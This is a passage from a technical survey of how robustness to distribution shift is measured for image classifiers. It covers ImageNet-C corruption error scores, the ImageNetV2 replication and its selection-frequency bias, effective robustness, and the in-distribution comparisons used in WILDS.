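| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

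From AlexNet to VGG-19, the mCE improves by 11 points while the relative mCE gets 23 points worse. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the mCE improves by 8 points and the relative mCE stays almost the same. The mCE can improve without the relative mCE improving when a new network gains about as much accuracy on clean images as on corrupted ones, so the gap between the two stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". The DenseNet and ResNeXt designs improve on ResNet-50 by both scores, and DenseNet-121 does so with a slightly higher clean error.

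mCE is the more useful score for choosing a classifier that will have to label corrupted images, because it depends on how many mistakes the model makes on them. Relative mCE is more useful for testing whether a new design loses less accuracy than AlexNet did, whatever its accuracy on clean images. Like the plain accuracy drop, relative mCE makes random guessing look robust. A model that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes has a relative mCE of about zero but an mCE of about 129. Neither score is enough to tell whether a model will cope with natural shifts.

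The claim that robustness barely changed also depends on measuring it by the drop in accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy fell by an average of 35.4 points from 56.5 percent, and ResNet-50's fell by an average of 36.9 points from 76.1 percent. By retention ratio, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust, since it keeps 52 percent of its accuracy and AlexNet keeps 37 percent.

Later researchers kept the names of the scores but changed the formulas. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) leaves out the division by AlexNet's errors, so its "mCE" is a plain error rate and its "relative mCE" a plain accuracy drop. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) also uses a plain error rate, averaged over 19 corruptions instead of 15. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study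 of pathology images, defines "relative corruption error" as the error on corrupted images divided by the error on clean ones.

| Definition | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| mCE, original | 100 | 76.7 |
| mCE as plain error rate | 78.9% | 60.8% |
| Relative mCE, original | 100 | 105.0 |
| Relative mCE as plain drop | 35.4 points | 36.9 points |
| Relative error as corrupted error over clean error | 1.8 | 2.5 |

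Comparing a plain error rate of 60.8 with a published mCE of 76.7 would suggest a large improvement where there is none. The last definition makes ResNet-50 look much less robust than AlexNet because ResNet-50's clean error is small, so even a moderate rise is large in proportion. The retention ratio is also a quotient of corrupted and clean performance, but it makes ResNet-50 look more robust.

### What the averages hide

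Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. Their benchmark, however, weights all 15 corruption types equally, so the three noise types make up a fifth of the score. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) compares a network trained on noisy images with one trained on both ordinary photographs and the repainted ones of Geirhos and colleagues. The noise-trained network has the higher average accuracy, 49 percent to 45, but only because of the noise types, where it scores about 65 percent to the other's 39. It is 1.5 points behind on the remaining 12 types, and 7 points behind on snow. It would still be the better choice if noise made up more than about 5 percent of the corrupted images in use, but the other network would be better for photographs of snowy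 roads.

Averaging over many corruption types helps expose methods that improve accuracy on one type but reduce it on the rest. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the images before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the program also blurred fine details in images without noise.

Dividing by AlexNet's drops gives corruption types uneven weights in the relative mCE. AlexNet loses 48.8 points to impulse noise and 13.0 to changed brightness, so one extra point lost to brightness raises another model's score nearly four times as much as one lost to impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression, which alone raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 117.9.

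Averaging over severities causes further problems, because the same severity number means different things for different corruptions. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) set the severities of ten corruptions using standard measures of how far an image differs from its original. Even so, at severity 5 one of its classifiers scored 5 percent with Gaussian noise and 47 percent with patches of the image masked. The top severity can also hide the object, in which case we learn little about the model from a wrong answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because this happens often.

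Two models can have almost the same average error but do better at different severities. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) gives the errors of one network on glass blur, from mildest to harshest, as 39, 50, 74, 78 and 84 percent. After further training, its errors were 38, 49, 74, 79 and 86 percent. The averages are 65.0 and 65.2, but the further training lowered error by one point at the two mildest severities and raised it by one or two points at the two harshest. Most of the increase in error with severity came between severities 2 and 3, where both versions' errors rose by about 25 points.

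ImageNet-C's five fixed severities also leave gaps in the range of corruption it tests. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much visual information each corrupted image had lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They split this range into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, the benchmark covered between 33 and 59 percent of the range. Hardly any of its images with Gaussian noise had lost less than half of their information. On the benchmark's Gaussian-noise images, a network trained only on repainted photographs beat a version also trained on ordinary ones, but the order reversed when Shen and colleagues measured accuracy over the whole range.

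### From one degree of shift to the next

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, asked how well accuracy at one degree of shift predicts accuracy at another. They made ten noisy versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of the noise rises by 0.08 with each degree, from 0 at degree 0 to 0.8 at degree 10.

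They trained networks on degrees 0 and 1 only. Some used empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training that minimises average error on the training data. Others used one of more than 20 methods designed to help with unfamiliar domains. For each method they trained 20 networks with different initial weights and settings, picked the three most accurate at degree 4, and tested those three at degrees 5 and 6. The table shows some of the average accuracies.

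| Network | Training method | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral Decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |

VREx with ResNet-50 had the largest proportional falls, losing half of its degree-4 accuracy by degree 5 and 73 percent by degree 6. A steep fall somewhere is not surprising, since the digits gradually disappear and accuracy must eventually drop to the level of guessing. The step from degree 4 to degree 5 also makes the noise a quarter stronger, which may not count as a slight change. The comparisons between methods are more worrying, because testing only at degree 4 would not have revealed how far apart some methods are at degree 6. ERM and Spectral Decoupling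 are 0.4 points apart at degree 4 and almost 22 points apart at degree 6, although the ERM networks varied so much there (±14.6 points) that the size of the gap is uncertain. CAD is just ahead of Mixup at degree 4 but more than 10 points behind at degree 6.

Li and colleagues then tried the reverse, training on clean images together with strongly shifted ones and testing on milder shifts. Networks trained this way on noisy digits handled all the milder noise well. The approach did not always work for rotated digits, where training with the strongest rotation could reduce accuracy at the mildest ones. For small photographs altered to look as if taken in the dark, training on moderately altered images helped with milder alterations, but training on the most strongly altered images lowered accuracy on mild shifts and even on clean images.

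Large-scale pretraining did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained only a final classifier on CLIP's internal features, using clean digits. On clean digits, it did as well as a network trained from scratch, but at the mildest noise level (degree 1), the ResNet-50 version of CLIP was more than 40 points behind. They attribute the gap to Gaussian noise being very rare in CLIP's training data. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that web images already contain the ImageNet-C corruptions.

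Similar evidence comes from images more realistic than handwritten digits with added noise. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce 14 shifts, such as heavy snow and painting style, at five strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. Among the network designs they compared, a standard vision transformer did best on the painting style at a low strength and worst at high ones. On the cartoon style, the designs ranked in the same order at every strength. They encourage researchers to report accuracy at each strength instead of a single number, though their own main comparison uses an average relative corruption error with AlexNet as the baseline.

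## ImageNetV2 and effective robustness: separating robustness from accuracy

When researchers corrupt an image, they know exactly what they changed. Natural shifts come from unaltered images, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is much harder to identify. The best-studied natural shift in image classification is from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet classifiers that was intended to avoid any shift.

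### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether almost a decade of tuning models on the same ImageNet images had inflated the published accuracies. They collected new images by repeating the steps that had produced the ImageNet validation set, which most researchers use as the test set. The cleanest check would have been a second random sample that the original team had kept hidden, but Recht and colleagues knew of none.

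Recht and colleagues downloaded candidate photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the original team had also searched, and kept to similar upload dates. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could match the new images to the old ones by selection frequency. For example, if 40 percent of the original goldfish had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish would come from that range. After removing wrongly labelled images by hand, they had 10,000 photographs, ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

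All the models did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well (in percent):

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2.$$

The slope helps to show how much of the drop came from tuning to the old test set. If tuning were the main cause, each point gained on the old images should have brought less than a point on the new ones, because researchers had more opportunity to tune later models. Instead, it brought 1.11 points. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10, where experiments are easier to run and have probably led to even more tuning. They concede that tuning could still account for about the same number of points in every model's drop, which would not affect the slope.

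Their own explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. To show how much the choice of images matters, they drew three test sets from the same Flickr pool:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
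| Ten most often selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The rule for choosing images thus changes average accuracy by 14 points, although all three sets contain correctly labelled images from the same source. "ImageNetV2" usually means the matched set. The lower accuracy on this set is puzzling because workers selected its images slightly more often than the original ones (0.73 compared with 0.71), so by this measure they should not have been harder.

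### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins match the rigged ones on those ten flips, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

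Something similar happens with images. The original team had already filtered ImageNet for clear examples, while the new Flickr pool still contained many poor ones. Suppose eight of ten workers select an image. It is more likely to be a mediocre image that scored well by chance if it came from the Flickr pool. Matching on these noisy scores therefore tends to pair the original images with worse ones.

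Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. They assume that $s$ follows a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which has more high values, in ImageNet. If $n$ workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

$$p_{\text{V2}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

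With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71 percent of the new set is distributed like ImageNet and 29 percent like the unfiltered pool. Hiring more workers reduces the unfiltered share but never brings it to zero.

As a check on the real images, 40 new workers judged each one. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, so the new images were worse after all. These workers were better qualified than those Recht and colleagues used, which may explain why both figures are higher than before. Repeating the matching on the original data with only five workers' answers per image increased the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the matching causes much of the gap.

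Finally, they estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's:

| Correction | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweight the images by the 40 workers' scores | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out workers | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

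Engstrom and colleagues prefer the last figure, which depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. But even the crudest correction halves the drop, and it still has some of the same bias. Their preferred correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. With that slope, later models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old ones. This weakens one argument against tuning as an explanation for the drop, though there is still no sign that later models gain less on the new images.

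Models still lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the correction attributes about 8 of those points to images that people select less often. This fits Recht and colleagues' view that the new images are harder. The corrected drop of 3.6 points is the better estimate of how much accuracy would fall on a faithful repetition of ImageNet, though the full 11.7 points is still a valid measure of how models cope with slightly less clear photographs.

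### Whether people find the new images harder

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five people trained to tell the 1,000 classes apart. The people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy exceeded the best model's by 4 points on ImageNet and 10 points on ImageNetV2. The equal human accuracy is compatible with ImageNetV2's lower selection frequencies, because a worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may pass over an image that a trained person would label correctly. But it also means that at least part of the drop is a weakness of the models, since the new images contain enough information for people to label them as accurately as the old ones.

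Scoring each image against a single label may also contribute to the drop. A photograph of a desk can show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but ImageNet counts only one as correct. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that about 48 percent of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and allowed each one as many guesses as an image had valid labels. They found a much smaller gap between the two test sets and attribute a substantial part of the usual drop to the scoring.

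However, extra labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 30.0 percent of ImageNet images and 34.4 percent of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels. If models do equally well on each kind of image in both sets, that 4.4-point difference can lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues also scored models against labels that allowed several answers, and accuracy still fell.

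### Effective and relative robustness

Whatever caused the drop, it affected the models so evenly that one could predict a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 from its accuracy on ImageNet. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this regularity to measure robustness. They count a model as robust only if its OOD accuracy is higher than its ID accuracy would predict. A flaw in the test set that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount matters less for this measure, because it lowers the predicted accuracy too.

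Taori and colleagues give the example of models A and B, whose accuracy drops by 5 and 14 points under shift, and they want to call A more robust. They consider in-distribution accuracy a confounder, since B may do better under shift simply because it is a better classifier everywhere.

To find the expected OOD accuracy, they first collect "standard" models, which have had only the usual ImageNet training data and no special method for robustness. They convert each model's two accuracies to the logit scale,

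$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and fit a straight line through the results. The logit scale stretches the range near 0 and 100 percent, so that going from 98 to 99 percent, which halves the errors, counts for much more than going from 50 to 51. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the straightest lines. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

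$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\bigr).$$

The line serves only to make the prediction. The subtraction itself uses ordinary percentage points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard models follow the line $\operatorname{logit}(\text{OOD})=0.9\operatorname{logit}(\text{ID})-0.5$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
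| Logit of ID accuracy | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Predicted logit of OOD accuracy | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 67.9% | 81.4% |
| Actual OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +7.1 points | −5.4 points |

Under distribution shift, A is about 7 points more accurate than a standard model with the same ID accuracy, and B is about 5 points less accurate than its own standard counterpart. But B is more accurate than A both in distribution and under shift, so effective robustness alone would be a poor guide to which model to use.

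Taori and colleagues deal with this by adding another measure, relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying a robustness method to $f$, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

If someone had made A by applying such a method to B, the method would have raised effective robustness by 12.5 points. But its relative robustness would be −1 point, and it would have lowered ID accuracy by 10 points, so the user would have been better off with B.

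Taori and colleagues say a useful robustness method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Positive relative robustness alone could come from any change that makes a model more accurate in general, such as a better network design. They agree that such changes are worthwhile but don't want to count them as robustness gains. Someone who only needs to choose a model could reasonably ignore this distinction.

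### Results for 204 models

The testbed contains 204 trained models, 78 of them standard, and 213 test conditions, most of which are synthetic corruptions at various severities. The natural shifts include four datasets from new sources: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For each dataset, Taori and colleagues calculated ID accuracy only on ImageNet images from matching classes. The table gives the $r^2$ of each fit, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

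| Shifted test set | $r^2$ for standard models |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.83 |

They suggest that the fit is worse on YTBB-Robust because its categories do not correspond well to ImageNet's. Both video sets are also small.

Most methods for improving robustness left models close to the line on these datasets. Among models at least as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50, the main exceptions had much more training data, and even their gains were small. These are some of the results on ImageNetV2:

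| Model and training | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
| Noisy Student, 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101, the same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| ResNet-50, blurred images | 31.9% | +1.3 |

Noisy Student's effective robustness of 1.1 points means that its accuracy drops by 7.5 points where the line predicts 8.6. Even 1.1 points may overstate the benefit of the data, because standard models also scatter around the line. Four standard ResNet-50s in the testbed range from −0.8 to +0.3, and GoogLeNet, a standard network from 2014, reaches +1.0. Only the gain of 2.1 points is clearly larger than this scatter. The network trained on blurred images has about the same effective robustness as the Instagram model,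 but it misclassifies two thirds of ordinary ImageNet images.

The amount of training data does not seem to affect effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and then on fewer classes. Accuracy changed, but the networks stayed on the line. They caution that adding new kinds of images to ImageNet may have a different effect from removing existing ones. Very large training sets also complicate the comparison, because they may contain images like those in the shifted test set.

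Both video collections also allow a harder test, which counts only a model's worst answer among similar frames. On the ImageNet-Vid-Robust version, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. The ResNet-50s among them had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points. Adversarial training had made them more consistent from frame to frame but so much less accurate overall that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on this test. On YTBB-Robust, the average effective robustness of all the adversarially trained models was +4.9 points, and the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50s was −0.7 points.

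### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues also used the testbed to ask whether models that resist synthetic shifts resist natural ones too. If so, researchers could test models on corrupted images, which are easy to make. The team excluded the standard models and correlated robustness to image corruptions with effective robustness on each natural dataset. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 for single frames from the two video collections. They conclude that there is often "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts.

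Some corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others. The correlation between robustness to changed brightness and robustness to ImageNetV2 was as high as 0.56 in one version of the test. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with changed brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2, almost the same as the −0.4 of a standard ResNet-50. Training on a corruption does not necessarily help with a natural shift, even when robustness to the two is correlated.

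In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue against an early version of this work, which they read as saying that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. They collected new datasets to test that claim. The renditions in ImageNet-R count as a natural shift because nobody altered the images for the test. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 Flickr photographs that were already blurred. A third dataset consists of shop fronts from Google Street View. They trained classifiers on shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on shops in France.

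They then tried two ways of altering training images. AugMix randomly combines simple changes, such as shifting the image or reducing its range of colours. DeepAugment passes each image through a network that produces a new image, and randomly disturbs the network's calculations. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50. They did not report results for the two methods combined on shop fronts.

| Test images | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
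|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-R, same classes | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| Four synthetic blurs from ImageNet-C | 65% | 54% | 55% | 45% |
| Real Blurry Images | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| Shop fronts, North America | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% | – |
| Shop fronts, France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | – |

On ImageNet-R, the two methods together lower the error by 10.7 points while the ID error stays almost the same, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. They also lower the error on real blur, but only by 7 points, compared with 20 on synthetic blur, so results on synthetic blur greatly overstate the benefit. The test on real blur uses 1,000 photographs, which gives each error rate a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points.

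On the shop fronts, by contrast, errors roughly double in France regardless of the training method, and DeepAugment raises them slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues also found little benefit on a fourth dataset, which changes how clothes appear in photographs, for instance by hiding parts of them. OOD performance on that dataset mostly rose only when ID performance did, as Taori and colleagues had reported for their own datasets.

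Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the new training methods to their testbed. A ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment had an effective robustness of +10.2 points on ImageNet-R but −0.1 on ImageNetV2, and it had no effective robustness on ObjectNet either. One adversarially trained model with a noise-reducing design had +22.7 effective and +5.7 relative robustness on ImageNet-R. By their own measures, then, methods based on synthetic changes can help with a natural shift. Some models trained on Instagram images also did well, but both teams warn that those images may include renditions, in which case ImageNet-R would be less of a shift for these models.

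The two teams' measurements are therefore largely compatible, and most of the disagreement is about how far to generalise from them. Altering training images helped when the natural shift, like the alterations, affected texture or sharpness. It helped little with French shop fronts or with the differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that Taori and colleagues' first set of natural shifts was too narrow to support a general rule. But they go too far in calling their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, because a good score on ImageNet-C would not have revealed the failures on French shop fronts. "Natural" describes only how researchers obtained the images, so there is little reason to expect the same methods to work for all natural shifts.

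### What effective robustness depends on

Effective robustness is a model's distance from a line fitted to standard models, so it depends partly on which models count as standard. Taori and colleagues put networks trained with AutoAugment among the standard models and those trained with AugMix among the robustness methods, although both methods train networks on images altered in varied ways. If AutoAugment helps on a shift, as it did on Yin and colleagues' altered images, counting it as standard raises the line and lowers every other model's effective robustness.

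The reference models also cover a limited range of accuracies. The best standard model in the testbed has 84.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and Noisy Student has 88.3 percent. Calculating Noisy Student's effective robustness of 1.1 points therefore requires extending the line beyond the models used to fit it.

The choice of scale can matter even more. Recht and colleagues tested an image classifier based on Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks, which scored 35.1 percent on ImageNet and 24.1 percent on ImageNetV2. The straight line they fitted to ordinary percentages predicts 18.8 percent on ImageNetV2, so the classifier appears to have more than 5 points of effective robustness. That is more than twice the largest gain on ImageNetV2 from extra data, but it is probably an artefact of the scale. Recht and colleagues got a better fit with the probit scale, which, like the logit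 scale, stretches both ends of the range.

Model B's score is just as sensitive. Suppose the only reference models had ID accuracies of 60 and 75 percent and lay exactly on the invented logit line, so their OOD accuracies were 46.6 and 62.0 percent. A straight line through those two points in ordinary percentages predicts about 77 percent for B, compared with 81.4 on the logit scale. B's effective robustness would then be about −1 point instead of −5.4, with no change in any measured accuracy.

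For some test sets, accuracy plotted against ImageNet accuracy does not follow a single line on either scale. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5 percent) on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each further point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues explain this bend as an artefact of how the images were chosen, and they fitted a separate line on each side of it. With a single line, a model's apparent robustness would have depended on its distance from the bend. Other shifts can break the linear pattern for other reasons, and effective robustness then has no clear baseline.

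Even with a perfect fit, a model with an effective robustness of zero can still lose accuracy under the shift. The standard ResNet-152 in Recht and colleagues' test lost 11.3 points on ImageNetV2, and its effective robustness in the testbed is +0.3. A reader who sees only the +0.3 cannot work out the 11.3-point drop or tell whether the model was accurate enough to use.

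## WILDS and DomainBed: choosing, or omitting, the in-distribution comparison

Effective robustness compares a model with other models that have the same ID accuracy. Another way to interpret a drop is to train a second model on some of the shifted data and see how much better it does. If it does badly too, the new data are probably harder. WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, includes this comparison for several datasets. DomainBed, a benchmark for models that must work in unfamiliar domains, reports OOD accuracy without ID accuracy.

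### Shifts from practice

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets, assembled with help from experts in the relevant fields. Every example belongs to a domain, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue sample or the camera that took a photograph. Some of the datasets test models on new domains. Others test them on subgroups that appear in the training data, mainly using worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. A few combine both kinds of shift.

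Three of the datasets show how varied the collection is. Camelyon17 has small images of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the model must decide whether each contains a tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. iWildCam has photographs from camera traps (motion-triggered wildlife cameras), and its test photographs come from 48 cameras absent from the training set. CivilComments has comments on online articles, which the model must classify as toxic or not. Each of its 16 groups pairs one of eight demographic identities that a comment may mention, such as "Muslim" or "female", with one of the two labels.

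Koh and colleagues trained standard networks with ERM and got these results:

| Dataset | Measure | ID | OOD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CivilComments | Average accuracy (ID), worst-group accuracy (OOD) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |

The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's labels for that species that are correct. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

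Koh and colleagues included only shifts that caused a large drop, so not every change of place or time should be expected to cause a drop of this size. They left out BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, after finding that models identifying which kinds of object were present showed no substantial drop across locations, weather or times of day.

### Five in-distribution comparisons

Koh and colleagues point out that the usual comparison, with ID accuracy measured on the training distribution $P$, changes the test set as well as the model's familiarity with it. They prefer to keep the test data fixed, drawn from the new distribution $Q$, and change the training data instead. They describe five possible comparisons:

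| Comparison | ID model trains on | ID test data | Labelled data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | $P$ | $P$ | A held-out part of the training domains | Harder test data look like an effect of the shift |
| Test-to-test | $Q$ | $Q$ | About as much from $Q$ as the original training set has from $P$ | With less data, the ID figure is too low |
| Mixed-to-test | $P$ and $Q$ | $Q$ | Some of $Q$ for training, with enough left for testing | The model has to fit both distributions, so the ID figure may be too low |
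| Average | $P$ | All groups together | Group labels for the test data | Some groups may be harder than others |
| Random split | $P$ and $Q$, shuffled | $P$ and $Q$, shuffled | Both datasets pooled | The ID and OOD test data differ |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison in principle, but none of the ten datasets has enough labelled data from the test domains. For mixed-to-test, Koh and colleagues usually replace part of the original training set with examples from $Q$, keeping its size about the same, and test on the remaining examples from $Q$.

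The train-to-train comparison takes the least work because it needs no second model. It is also reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, since the training and test domains should then be equally hard on average. Koh and colleagues use it for iWildCam for this reason. They chose the fifth Camelyon17 hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, rather than at random.

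### Separating harder data from failed transfer

Let $A_{P\to Q}$ be the accuracy of a model that trains on $P$ and takes its test on $Q$. The usual drop then splits into two parts:

$$A_{P\to P}-A_{P\to Q}=\underbrace{(A_{P\to P}-A_{Q\to Q})}_{\text{difficulty gap}}+\underbrace{(A_{Q\to Q}-A_{P\to Q})}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

The difficulty gap is the part of the accuracy drop that would remain even if the model had trained on the test distribution $Q$. The transfer gap is the rest of the drop, which comes from training on a different distribution. A train-to-train comparison gives only the sum of the two gaps, whereas a test-to-test comparison gives the transfer gap. A mixed-to-test comparison estimates the transfer gap with a model trained on both distributions instead of one trained on $Q$.

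For four of the datasets, Koh and colleagues report enough results to calculate both parts:

| Dataset | Train-to-train ID | Mixed-to-test ID | OOD | Total drop | Difficulty gap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 82.9 | 71.0 | 22.2 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
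| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 | −3.9 | 9.9 |

In GlobalWheat, a model is trained to find wheat heads in pictures of European fields and tested on pictures of fields in North America and Australia. Half of the 27.5-point drop remains when pictures from the test fields are added to the training set. One reason could be that wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. The transfer gap also varies between fields, from 1.2 points in Saskatoon, Canada, to 31.0 in one set of pictures from Maricopa, Arizona.

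In RxRx1, the model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. The test images come from new batches of experiments, but they include slightly more of the cell type that is easiest to classify. The difficulty gap is therefore negative, and the train-to-train drop of 6.0 points understates the effect of the shift. The 9.9-point transfer gap may be somewhat too large, because each compartment of a laboratory plate appears in two images and the mixed training set includes one image from the same compartments that appear in the test.

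The Camelyon17 split is rougher because Koh and colleagues added only one of the fifth hospital's ten slides to the training set. A model trained on more of those slides would probably do better, so the true transfer gap is probably larger than 11.9 points. Accuracy also varied so much between training runs that, even with ten runs of each model, the 95 percent margin of error on that gap is about 7 points.

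The 93.2 percent measures accuracy on new parts of familiar slides, because the ID images come from the same 30 slides as the training images. Neighbouring images overlap, so some ID images probably show the same tissue as training images. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the model would do on a new patient at a hospital in the training set. Part of the 10.3-point "difficulty gap" may come from moving to any new slide, even one from a familiar hospital.

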